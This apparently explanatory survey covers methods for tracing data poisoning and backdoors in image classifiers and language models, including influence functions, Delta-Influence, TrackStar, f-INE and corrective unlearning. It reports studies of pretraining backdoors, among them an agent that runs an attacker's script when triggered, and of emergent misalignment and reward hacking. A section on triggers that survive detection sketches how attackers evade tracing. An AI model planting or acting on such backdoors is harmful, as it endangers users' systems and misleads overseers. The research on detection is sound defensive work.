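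Li and colleagues tested the method on three attacks and three image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They compared it with five other detectors and combined detection with five ways of unlearning, including retraining. Their method gave the best unlearning in every setting. These results are strong evidence that the method helps to repair a network, but not that it flags few enough clean images to support an accusation.

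### Changing the label does most of the work

The 2024 version also tested changing the label and changing the image separately. Changing only the image missed most of the poison in one CIFAR-10 attack that used a pattern in the image's frequencies as its trigger. Changing only the label found most of the poison, which is surprising if the method works by breaking the trigger, since a new label leaves the trigger intact.

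The formula for cross-entropy shows what the label change does. Write a_k for the score that the network gives class k before it turns the scores into probabilities, y for the wrong answer and y′ for the new label. The loss on the failure event is

F = log Σₖ exp(a_k) − a_y

If only the label changes, the logarithm is the same in both losses, which leaves

F′ − F = a_y − a_y′

The right-hand side is the wrong answer's lead over the new label, so the shift estimates how much removing z would change that lead. If the new label is "stop", removing a stickered sign should reduce the lead of "speed limit" over "stop", so that sign's shift is negative.

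With two classes, the original loss already depends only on this lead. Changing the label then multiplies every score by the same negative number (−99 if the network gives the wrong answer a probability of 99%), so ranking by size of drop reproduces the original ranking. The label change can therefore improve the ranking only when there are more classes. With ten classes, the original loss mixes the leads over all nine other answers and gives most weight to the closest competitors, while the shift isolates one of those leads.

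Clean speed-limit signs also support "speed limit" over "stop", so they can still cause false alarms. Their shifts should usually be smaller, because they have less in common with the failing photograph.

Changing only the image can even be counterproductive. If the change disables the sticker while the label stays "speed limit", the network gives that label a low probability. The gradient of the loss then becomes much larger, which can raise the scores of the poisoned images. The frequency pattern may also have survived the changes to the image.

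In *Unlearning-Enhanced Website Fingerprinting Attack*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied the same comparison to classifiers that use traffic patterns to identify which website a person is visiting through Tor, an anonymity network. A website can poison such a classifier by adding a trigger to its traffic while someone is collecting training data. Yuan and colleagues took the traffic from a few known failures, randomly assigned it to other websites, and inserted, split, merged or reversed parts of it. They flagged the training examples whose scores changed by more than a threshold.

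The researchers then weakened the parameters that mattered a lot for the flagged data and little for the rest, instead of retraining the network. Accuracy settled at about 80% both on ordinary test data and on inputs with the trigger. But they chose the threshold by experiment, which is easier for researchers who planted the poison than for an investigator who hasn't found it yet.

### The opposite rule for language models

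Li (2025), in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, adapted the comparison to instruction fine-tuning, which trains a language model on examples of instructions and suitable responses. Li fine-tuned T5-small, a small language model, on 50,000 examples covering ten tasks. To poison 1,000 of them (2%), Li replaced people's names with "James Bond" and changed the label to positive.

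The attack worked unevenly. Compared with fine-tuning on clean data, poisoning raised the share of positive answers from 51% to 63% on Amazon reviews, but only from 62.1% to 64.4% across all 32 test tasks.

Li's alterations reverse the content of the test input but keep the trigger. Suppose the trigger is the name James Bond, and an added phrase turns a film review that mentions him from praise into criticism. A clean training example that pushed the model towards an answer should now push against it, so its influence score should change sign. A poisoned example acts through the name, which is still there, so its score should stay strong. Li's original rule therefore flags examples whose strong scores don't change, while Delta-Influence flags examples whose scores fall.

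This rule failed when Li used a single transformation, which put "Sorry, NOT" before each test input and "!!!" after it. Li applied it to the 100 test inputs with the highest concentration of trigger words. The method flagged 653 training examples, of which 23 were poisoned, a precision of 3.5%. Flagging examples at random from the full fine-tuning set would have achieved 2%. Li blames the simple threshold. The model may also have been too weak to recognize that the added words reversed the meaning, since its accuracy on a selection of tasks was 56.5% both before and after fine-tuning. In that case, any influential clean example whose score did not change sign would look poisoned.

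The improved method uses six transformations, two from each of three categories:

- Lexicon changes put "Not:" before the text or replace words with their antonyms.
- Semantic changes paraphrase the text or turn it into a question such as "Is it not true that …?"
- Structural changes insert "never" or "not" into the sentence or reorder its clauses.

Li combines the resulting scores in two ways. The variance rule flags the training examples whose scores vary most across the transformations, and the voting rule flags those that look suspicious in several categories. Li tested both rules on 1,000 film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, 33 (3.3%) of which were poisoned. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. The numbers of flagged reviews were calculated from the reported precision and recall.

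| Rule | Reviews flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | about 30 | 100% | 91% | 95.2% |
| Variance | about 50 | 66% | 100% | 79.5% |
| Both combined | about 100 | 33% | 100% | 49.6% |

The variance rule flagged 50 reviews when only 33 were poisoned, so its precision of 66% was the highest possible at that cut-off. But an investigator who does not know how many reviews are poisoned could easily set the cut-off far too high or too low.

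The gain over a single transformation is hard to measure because the baseline figures conflict. In Li's comparison, the single transformation has 100% recall and 3.5% precision. On this sample, that would mean flagging about 940 of the 1,000 reviews, which does not match the 23 hits among 653.

It is also unclear why the variance rule works. Li argues that clean scores reverse consistently while the transformations affect the trigger in different ways. Yet only four of the six transformations are meant to reverse the meaning of a review; paraphrasing and reordering clauses preserve it. By the reasoning behind the original rule, clean scores should therefore change sign under only some transformations, while poisoned scores should stay much the same. The variance rule instead treats greater variation in scores as a sign of poisoning.

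Li set the thresholds using two categories of transformation and tested the detector on the third, which it had not seen. F1 was 82% when lexicon changes were held out, 90% for semantic changes and 87% for structural ones. On average, F1 was 86%, precision 79% and recall 96%. The result suggests that the thresholds are not tied to particular wordings. The trigger was the same throughout, so the result does not show that the thresholds would work for another attack.

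### Results on other models

Li also poisoned 1% of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, by inserting the same name and replacing the solution with "James Bond always wins." The model was DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. Li reversed the test questions by putting "What is the opposite of" before each one, although mathematics problems usually have no obvious opposite. Many scores changed sign, but less cleanly than in the sentiment task.

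Six of the ten highest-ranked training problems were poisoned, as were 15 of the top 100. Only one problem in 100 was poisoned overall, so the ranking is useful. After Li removed the top 100 problems and retrained, the model stopped giving the attacker's answer and its accuracy was unchanged. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so roughly 60 poisoned ones should have remained. That may have been too few for the attack to work, but Li reports no comparison with removing 100 problems at random.

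Li could not run the full set of transformations on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, because of memory limits. With 5% of the data poisoned, a simple cut-off on the influence scores caught every poisoned example at 5.9% precision. It did so by flagging about 85% of the data, which is hardly better than flagging everything. The successful result with six transformations therefore comes from one small model, 1,000 reviews and one trigger phrase. Even in that experiment, computing the scores took up to four hours on an Nvidia A100 graphics card.

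### Triggers that survive the alteration

An attacker can choose a trigger with these methods in mind. For example, a faint pattern across the whole image is harder to remove by cropping or covering part of a photograph than a small sticker is. An attacker who expects particular image changes could also apply them to the poisoned images before adding those images to the training data, so that the network learns to recognise the altered trigger.

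Some triggers are part of an image's content. The trigger in the physical backdoor that Shan and colleagues traced was a pair of eyeglasses, which most random image changes would not remove. Altering the input may also fail to expose attacks that use no trigger. For example, an altered copy of the fish photograph that Shafahi and colleagues targeted may still be close to the poison in the network's internal representation.

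Li's original rule looks for scores that don't change when the input is transformed, so the attacker's goal is reversed, and they want a trigger that the transformations disturb. "James Bond" is a convenient trigger for the investigator because none of the six transformations is designed to change a name. Several of them would directly disturb a trigger such as the word "not" or an unusual order of clauses. The poisoned scores might then change along with the clean ones, and the rule would miss them.

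An attacker can't evade the label change in Delta-Influence in the same way, because the method doesn't depend on disturbing the trigger. The attacker would have to weaken the connection between the poisoned images and the wrong answer. The random labels that Rose and colleagues used against unlearning would be a natural test, since a poisoned image with some other label might not support the wrong answer in the failure event.

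These experiments do not show whether altering the input still exposes the poison when the attacker anticipates the alteration. *Delta-Influence* does not test triggers built to survive its transformations. Yuan and colleagues explicitly assume that the trigger cannot adapt to the transformation, and Li tried only one trigger phrase. By contrast, Hammoudeh and Lowd, and separately Shan and colleagues, let a simulated attacker design poison against their methods. Until someone runs such a test on input alteration, the reported detection rates apply only to attackers who do not know how the investigator will alter the input.

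### From a trace to a repaired model

A trace often finds only part of the poison, and *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains why deleting what it finds may fail. Unlearning research usually treats retraining without the unwanted data as ideal, assuming the developer knows all of it. If the developer knows only part of it, retraining can bring the poisoned behaviour back, as Schoepf also warns. Corrective unlearning aims to remove the effect of all the manipulated data, starting from the known part. Li and colleagues found that existing unlearning algorithms often struggle with this when only a few affected examples are known.

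An investigator could correct the identified examples instead of deleting them. For example, changing the label on a photograph of a stickered stop sign from "speed limit" to "stop" would teach the network to ignore the sticker. Relabeling can't fix clean-label poison because its labels are already correct.

Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared deleting harmful training examples with correcting them in a case of emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples also behaves badly on unrelated questions. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and as many ordinary chats. There was no trigger, and he knew which examples were harmful. He deleted some of them, or had another model replace the bad answers with correct ones, and trained again with three random seeds. The table shows the average share of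 coherent answers that a judge model rated as misaligned on 56 general questions. With the original data, the share was 28.5%.

| Share of bad examples treated | After deletion | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The difference at 10% could be due to chance, but the differences at 25% and 50% were statistically significant. Correcting 25% also beat deleting it by 5.1 percentage points on a second model and by 14.9 points with bad financial advice. Deletion always left at least half of the bad advice in place, so these results show the weakness of incomplete deletion but not the effect of removing all the bad advice.

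Correct answers to other medical questions also helped. When Epifano deleted 25% of the bad advice and added the same number of correct answers to new medical questions, the rate was 23.1%, between the results for deletion and correction. He also tried repairing models that had already learned the bad advice. A short round of further training on corrected answers lowered the rate from 28.5% to 2.4%, and correct answers to other medical questions lowered it to 2.5%. The same amount of training on ordinary chats lowered it only to 14.9%. An investigator may therefore be able to make this kind of repair knowing only the subject of the poisoned examples, without identifying them.

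Epifano's attempt to locate the bad advice by attribution failed a test on held-out data. Of the 685 examples it ranked highest, 159 were harmless chats, and correcting all 685 gave a rate of 25.1%. Using a model to read the examples and pick the 685 most harmful did better, lowering the rate to 22.3%. That cost a few dollars, while attribution took about 12 hours on an Nvidia H100 graphics card. Reading works here because bad medical advice is recognisable, but it would be much less useful against clean-label poison.

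## Do these methods work on large language models?

Epifano searched fewer than 14,000 fine-tuning examples. Pretraining data, the text from which a language model first learns to predict the next token (a word fragment), is tens of thousands of times larger. C4, a public collection of English web pages, has 365 million documents and about 160 billion tokens. Developers can select fine-tuning data themselves, but anyone can publish a web page that may end up in the pretraining data.

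### How much poison an attack needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to attack models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were too few. They trained 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the data. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger and several hundred random tokens, which taught the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents supplied 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would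 make large models hard to poison.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) found that larger models needed more poison. On one fine-tuning dataset, the attack required 3% poison for a 7-billion-parameter model, 5% for 13 billion and 10% for 30 billion. Its attack uses a combination of triggers, which may be harder to learn than a single one.

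If the documents in the largest pretraining run were as long as those in C4, the 250 poisoned ones would be among about 600 million. A tracing method that wrongly flagged one clean document in a million would produce about 600 false positives, more than twice the number of poisoned documents.

Backdoors can cause failures that are harder to notice than gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in agents that run commands on a user's computer. When the trigger appears, the agent downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poison, and then turned each model into an agent through three further stages of training on clean data. In the most effective version, the trigger was any file path containing the word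 "anthropic". The poison looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note on a code change that mentions the command in passing.

The backdoor survived the clean training, and the attack success rate for the largest model was 92.7%. Hu and colleagues ran the agent 32 times on each test request and counted the request as a success if the command appeared at least once, because a real attacker gets many chances and needs only one. In a single run, the rate was 50.9%. If every request had that same chance, at least one of the 32 runs would almost always succeed, so the backdoor must work only rarely on some requests.

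The contrast was greater when the trigger was a rare string of characters, which worked on 1.8% of requests in a single run and on 10.5% at least once in 32 runs. If every request had had the same 1.8% chance, about 44% would have succeeded at least once in 32 runs, so the successes must have been concentrated on a few requests. An investigator may therefore have to repeat a failing request many times to reproduce the failure. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the rare string still worked at least once in 32 runs on 1.4% of requests, although this result comes from a single trained model.

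An investigator could probably trace this attack without gradients by searching the training data for the attacker's web address, which appears in both the poisoned documents and the failing command. Gradients are more useful when the poison and the failure share no distinctive text.

### Making the scores affordable

For a model with 8 billion parameters, one gradient takes up 32 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Storing one such gradient for every document in C4 would take 11.7 million terabytes. In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) estimate that computing the gradients costs about as much as one pass of training over all the data, often more than $1 million for pretraining. An investigator would want to compute them once, store much smaller versions and reuse those for every failure.

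The Hessian is a separate problem. EK-FAC makes it manageable with two simplifications. It first ignores the curvature between weights in different layers, which leaves one block of the Hessian per layer. It then approximates each block by two small matrices:

H(layer) ≈ A ⊗ B

A describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and B does the same for the loss gradients at its outputs. The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of A by every entry of B. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its block has 281 trillion entries, while A and B have 17 million each. Only A and B need to be inverted, because multiplying the layer's gradient, arranged as a matrix G, by the inverse of the block gives B⁻¹GA⁻¹. EK-FAC also re-estimates the strength of the curvature in each direction from actual gradients.

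In 2023, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* used the EK-FAC approximation on models with up to 52 billion parameters. The previous record was 300 million. But EK-FAC uses full gradients, which are too large to store, so each new failure requires another pass over the training data. The paper searched only a small sample of the pretraining text. Researchers still use EK-FAC on small models, but searches of whole training datasets now rely on compressed gradients.

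TRAK compresses a gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix P with far fewer rows than the model has parameters. On average, this preserves dot products. The influence score becomes

score(z) ∝ (P∇F)ᵀ (PHPᵀ)⁻¹ (P∇L_z)

where the projected Hessian is also small. If P has k rows, two unrelated gradients typically end up with a cosine of about 1/√k instead of exactly 0. That is only 0.004 for k = 65,536. Among 365 million unrelated documents, however, the highest accidental cosine would be around 0.02, and for k = 4,096 it would be around 0.09. A poisoned document has to score higher than that to stand out.

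For 8 billion parameters and k = 4,096, the random matrix itself would take up 128 terabytes. LoGra, the method of Choe and colleagues, reduces this to about one gigabyte by using the structure of the gradient. In a linear layer, the gradient is a sum over tokens of products between the layer's input vector and the loss gradient at its output. LoGra shortens both vectors before multiplying them. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, it could shorten each vector to 64 numbers and get a 64 × 64 gradient without computing the full one. On an 8-billion-parameter model and a billion tokens of text, LoGra processed data up to 6,500 times faster than EK-FAC. Its accuracy was competitive in smaller tests.

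| Stored for each document | Size per document | Size for all of C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 32 gigabytes | 11.7 million terabytes |
| 65,536 numbers | 262 kilobytes | 96 terabytes |
| 4,096 numbers | 16 kilobytes | 6 terabytes |

Once the gradients are stored, tracing a new failure takes one more gradient and a search. The same is true for each altered copy of the failing input, so the comparisons in Delta-Influence would also require little compute.

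Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched all of C4 in this way for an 8-billion-parameter model. Their method, TrackStar, represents each document by

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P [∇L_z / √V]

and scores it by the cosine between G(z) and the same vector for the model's output. V is the typical squared size of each gradient entry, and dividing by its root keeps a few parameters with large gradients from dominating. R is a matrix of correlations between projected gradients, and it takes the place of the Hessian. Chang and colleagues estimate R partly from the test questions themselves, so that it suppresses whatever the questions have in common, such as their wording. Without this step, many of the highest-ranked documents merely resembled the question template.

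They also showed how misleading a small test can be. TRAK had to find sentences that state a given fact. With 300 distractors, it scored 0.401, where 1 means that a correct sentence always ranks first. With all 19.6 million sentences as candidates, it scored 0.001, mainly because of its choice of output function and because it did not scale gradients to the same length.

TrackStar was better than TRAK at finding sentences that state the fact, but a classical search method that matches words was better than both. The sentences TrackStar retrieved had more effect on the model, though. Training the model for one more step on one of them raised the probability of the correct answer more than doing the same with a sentence from the other methods. That test is closer to what a tracer needs, although adding an example at the end of training is not the same as removing it from the start.

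The newest methods compress further. LoRIF stores 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024 and has handled models with 70 billion parameters. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) builds on LoRIF but computes gradients only for the last four blocks of layers and leaves out the Hessian. The resulting method processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight Nvidia H100 graphics cards. At that rate, C4 would take about 16 days if its documents were of similar length.

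Reddy and colleagues argue that they can drop the Hessian because they need only a ranking. But dropping it can also change the ranking, as Koh and Liang saw with handwritten digits, so the choice has to be judged by its results. One test used models in which fine-tuning on insecure code had caused emergent misalignment. The researchers compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of the models' harmful answers to unrelated questions. By chance, a random insecure example would outscore a random secure one 50% of the time. It did so 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model. The models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones, which may explain part of the difference in scores between the two sets.

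### Scores that change from run to run

Influence scores depend on a model's random starting parameters and on the order of its training data. An example tends to score higher if it comes early in training, when the model still has a lot to learn. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, demonstrated this with a small network for handwritten digits. They swapped two images of the digit 1 in the training order and changed nothing else. One image's score was high when it came first and much lower when it came second. A vendor might therefore be accused on the basis of one training run but not another.

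Panda and colleagues therefore define influence through a hypothesis test. The test involves a hypothetical collection of models, many trained with a set of examples S and many without it. A statistician receives one model's loss on the failure event and has to decide whether S was in that model's training data. The easier this is to decide, the more influence S has, and if S has no influence, the statistician can only guess.

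The statistician can make two kinds of error. Let α be the probability of wrongly concluding that S was absent, and β the probability of wrongly concluding that it was present. The influence of S is then

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In other words, μ is the distance between two bell curves that would be equally hard to tell apart. If the statistician accepts an α of 5%, they recognise 26% of the models trained without S when μ is 1, and 91% when μ is 3. In general, one number can't describe every trade-off between the two errors. Panda and colleagues prove that it is enough when training consists of many similar small steps, for much the same reason that sums of many random numbers follow a bell curve.

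Training hundreds of models would take far too much compute, so f-INE takes its samples from a single run. At each checkpoint, it measures how similar the gradient of the failure event is to the gradients of a random batch that includes S, and to those of a batch that doesn't. It computes μ from how well the two sets of measurements separate. Measurements from one run are not independent, so f-INE subtracts the values from a second model, which is meant to correct for this. The result is still an estimate of what would happen over many separate runs.

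Panda and colleagues tested f-INE on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They added 50 biased examples about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions with answers. The biased examples made the model's answers on both subjects more negative. They then ranked the training data by its influence on ten test questions per subject. For Biden, the top 20% of the f-INE ranking held more than 60% of the biased examples, compared with 44% for LESS, averaged over three training runs. A random ranking would have put 20% there. The relative spread of the scores between runs was also 64% smaller for f-INE than for LESS.

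LESS averages similarity over checkpoints, which can hide an unusual example. One poisoned answer was a short story about Biden's childhood with only slightly negative remarks. The two sets of measurements for this story had nearly the same average, but one had a long tail. f-INE ranked the story in the top 10%, while LESS gave it a score close to zero. f-INE improves on LESS, but its ranking is still far from good enough to justify an accusation of poisoning. Its top 20% contains a little over 200 examples, of which only about one in seven would be a biased example about Biden, and nearly 40% of the biased examples about Biden would be missing.

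### Combining influence with other checks

A ranking of that quality can serve as a shortlist for a second check. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) uses such a shortlist to protect models that summarise documents. The attacker alters the summaries in the fine-tuning data to reverse their sentiment, add toxic language, change a fact or introduce social bias. The attack uses no trigger, so the model misbehaves on ordinary documents.

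The defence uses DataInf, a fast approximation of the influence function, to estimate each training example's influence on 1,000 clean documents, and keeps the top 20%. Separate programs then check the shortlisted summaries for each type of manipulation. Finally, the defence makes the model unlearn the flagged examples by updating it in small steps that increase its loss on them.

With 10% of the data poisoned, the shortlist contained between 71% and 86% of the poison, depending on the model and the attack. Between 36% and 43% of the shortlisted examples were poisoned, about four times the share in the full dataset. After the second check, 86% to 96% of the examples still flagged were poisoned. Much of that precision comes from the checks, which Thota and Nilizadeh designed for the same four manipulations they tested. An investigator facing an unexpected type of manipulation might have only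 the shortlist.

Thota and Nilizadeh report recall of 84% to 94%, but these figures need correcting because filtering a shortlist cannot recover poison that was left off it. For biased summaries in Vicuna-13B, for example, they report 84% recall from a shortlist containing 71% of the poison. The 84% probably refers only to shortlisted poison, in which case the defence found about 60% of the total. On the same reading, the best results would be around 80%. When the attacker spread the poison evenly across high, medium and low influence, the reported recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%, and the share of all poison found was presumably much lower.

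Unlearning removed the unwanted behaviour in 85.3% of cases and barely affected the quality of the summaries. It took 14 minutes on average. Complete retraining took 18 minutes and removed the behaviour entirely, so unlearning was hardly worthwhile in this case. Unlearning saves more time on large models, for which Thota and Nilizadeh report about eight minutes of unlearning compared with several hours of retraining.

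*TraceGuard* uses influence in a looser sense. It filters collections of images and captions before training, so it needs neither a failure event nor the gradients of the model it protects. It assumes that a small set of poison can succeed only if its examples push the model in the same direction. Such examples should share visible patterns in the data, such as a phrase that recurs in the captions of otherwise different images. TraceGuard measures six such patterns with existing image and text models, then removes the examples that rank high on several of them.

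Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. In one comparison, the BadCLIP++ attack still succeeded more than 87% of the time after examples were removed at random, but only 4.2% of the time after TraceGuard removed the same number.

Finding most of the poison did not always stop the attack. In an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, TraceGuard caught 91% of the poison, but removing only that poison left the attack success rate at 79%. Removing all the poison lowered the rate to 1.6%. This is a counterexample to Shan and colleagues' suggestion that most of the poison a trace misses is ineffective.

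TraceGuard also missed the BadCLIP++ poison at every poisoning rate tested below 5%, and it removed 5% to 20% of the data from datasets that contained no poison. It would be of little use against 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of millions.

### Why the studies disagree

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. In one test, they mixed harmful examples with ordinary ones and checked whether the highest-ranked example for a harmful answer was itself harmful. Three gradient-based scores were right 82.5% to 95% of the time when half the data was harmful, but only 0.1% to 21.2% of the time when 8% was harmful.

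Results for backdoors were similar. The highest-ranked example contained the right trigger in 72% to 82% of cases when the data had one trigger, and in 16% to 52% when it had three or five different triggers. A simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of the two texts and uses no gradients, was right at least 95% of the time in all these tests. It was less good at finding the rest of the harmful data. For one model, it recovered only 16% of the harmful examples when they made up 8% of the data.

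The first of Li, Zhao and colleagues' three explanations is that damping makes the inverse Hessian almost a multiple of the identity matrix, so the score reduces to a dot product of gradients. In their experiments, scores with and without the Hessian were often nearly identical. However, their proof covers less than it seems to, because when the Hessian has low rank, damping dominates in most directions but not in the few high-curvature directions where training gradients mainly lie. The second explanation is that it is hard to know when fine-tuning has converged, and the scores were unstable as training went on.

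Their third explanation is that changes in parameters do not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, although only the harmful data destroyed the model's safety training. But equal distances are not evidence against influence functions, because an influence function also depends on the direction of the change, through the gradient of the test output.

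The low-loss penalty is a more likely cause. Li, Zhao and colleagues define their gradient scores without dividing by the gradient's length. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's test on RoBERTa, renormalised scores, which include this division, succeeded where plain influence functions failed. Chang and colleagues found the same correction essential for searching 19.6 million sentences, and f-INE and LESS both use cosines, which also divide by length. This explanation would be easy to test by repeating the experiments of Li, Zhao and colleagues with renormalised scores.

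The studies also measure different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Unwanted share of the data | Scored against | Result for gradient scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhao and colleagues | 8% | One harmful answer | Top example is harmful in 0.1–21.2% of cases |
| Panda and colleagues | About 5% | Ten questions | Over 60% of the Biden examples in the top 20% |
| Thota and Nilizadeh | 10% | 1,000 clean documents | 71–86% of the poison in the top 20% |
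| Reddy and colleagues | 50% | Many harmful answers | Insecure example outscores secure one in 60.4–86.5% of pairs |

A ranking can place 60% of the poison in its top fifth and still have a harmless example in first place. The studies with more favourable results also combine scores over many test inputs, which averages out noise. An investigator with only one failure cannot do this, but might find more failures by running the model on similar inputs.

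The share of poison matters most for pretraining. All four studies used fine-tuning data in which at least about 5% of the examples were unwanted, and none started from a backdoor planted in pretraining. A ranking that narrows the search to the top fifth of the data is useful for 1,000 instructions but would be almost useless for C4, where the top fifth is 73 million documents. Later training on other data also moves the parameters away from the minimum that influence functions assume.

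How well internal representations work also depends on the test. Li, Zhao and colleagues counted an example as correct if it belonged to the same category as the failing input or contained the same trigger, and such texts naturally have similar representations. They did not use retraining to establish which individual examples had caused each answer. The insecure code that made models give harmful advice looks nothing like the advice, and a note on a code change looks little like a command from an agent. Gradients have a better chance of linking such training data to the behavior it causes, though results from Reddy and colleagues suggest that they do so unevenly.

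Methods can disagree about the same model, so the choice of method can affect who is blamed. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever type of method supports their claim, even after other methods have failed to support it. An investigator can guard against this by choosing the methods before seeing any rankings and disclosing all of their results.

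## What if no small set of examples is to blame?

Most tracing methods look for a set of bad examples that an investigator can separate from the rest of the training data, and they tend to assume that this set would cause the failure on its own. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), named after the homeopathic claim that dilution makes a remedy stronger, describes poison that violates the second assumption. A model trained on the poison alone learns little or none of the unwanted behaviour, but a model trained on the poison mixed with clean data of the same kind learns a backdoor.

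### Clean data that activates a backdoor

In the main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were lists of integers, so no training example contained a German word. Without that instruction, the same model wrote clean lists for users with other names or no name. The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on these lists and asked the copies ordinary questions.

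A copy trained on 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. A copy trained on the same 5,000 plus 100,000 clean lists answered in German 72.0% of the time when the question mentioned Michael and 0% of the time otherwise. Longer training doesn't explain the difference, because training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps still produced no German answers. The amount of poison wasn't the main obstacle either, since training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time.

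Clarke and colleagues found the effect in three other settings. The table gives the rate of the unwanted behaviour on inputs that contain the trigger.

| Training data | Unwanted behaviour | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Archaic bird names | Answers like a 19th-century person | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Reward hacking | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
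| Handwritten digits | Classifies other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The third row matters most for safety. Reward hacking means meeting a grading criterion literally without doing the task properly. The poisoned examples showed a model doing this under an inoculation prompt. Such a prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model will not show it when the prompt is absent. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to similar tasks under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Every training set had 970 examples, so a mixture with 20% poison contained only 194 poisoned ones. Even so, under the inoculation prompt, the model trained on this mixture was misaligned more than twice as often as the model trained on 970 poisoned examples. Before any fine-tuning, the rate was 4.3%. Under the ordinary assistant prompt, the model trained on the mixture was misaligned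 in 4.5% of its answers.

This result is less convincing than the one for number lists. The increase is smaller, each setting had only three runs, and the researchers report each run at its highest rate, which inflates the figures somewhat. But this kind of backdoor doesn't require an attacker, because a developer who uses inoculation prompts could create one by accident.

In the digit experiment, the poison had an effect even without clean data. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. With or without clean data, the trained network classified almost every patched 0 to 4 as a 7. Adding clean data made the patch also work on 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never carried it in training. Someone who tested the network trained without clean data on only those four digits would have concluded that the poison did very little.

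The clean data has to resemble the poison. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, the rate of German answers fell to 0%. For reward hacking, a general instruction dataset gave a misalignment rate of 9.7%, and mathematics problems gave 6.0%, no higher than poison alone. The trigger is also necessary, since removing the names from every prompt eliminated German answers in all nine settings tested. However, a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

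### Why contrast helps

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalising large coefficients. One coefficient, u, belongs to the task of continuing number lists, and the other, v, belongs to the name Michael. The poisoned examples contain both features and carry the trait, so they push u + v towards 1. The clean examples contain the task without the name or the trait, so they push u towards 0. In effect, the regression minimises

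n_p(1 − u − v)² + (a + q n_c)u² + c v²

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set the penalties on the two coefficients. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

v = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

An ordinary question can mention Michael but doesn't ask for number lists, so v alone determines how much of the trait appears in the answer. In the model, a is assumed to be much smaller than c, because the task takes up most of each training example and the name is only one word.

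With the paper's illustrative constants, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give u = 0.96 and v = 0.03, so the trait attaches to number lists, where nobody would notice it. Adding 100,000 clean examples with q = 1 gives u = 0.01 and v = 0.76, so the trait attaches to the name instead. Clarke and colleagues treat this as a simplified hypothesis. It doesn't account for the choice of optimiser, which mattered in their experiments, or explain why Gemma eventually learned from poison alone.

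The regression can also show what influence scores would do with such data. An example's influence on v is the rate at which v grows as one adds examples of its kind. For a poisoned example, this is v²c/n_p², and for a clean one it is v²cq/(a + q n_c)². Both are positive. With the same constants and 5,000 poisoned examples, the scores compare as follows:

| Clean examples | v | Score of a poisoned example divided by score of a clean one |
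|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| 5,000 | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| 20,000 | 0.73 | 16 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 400 |

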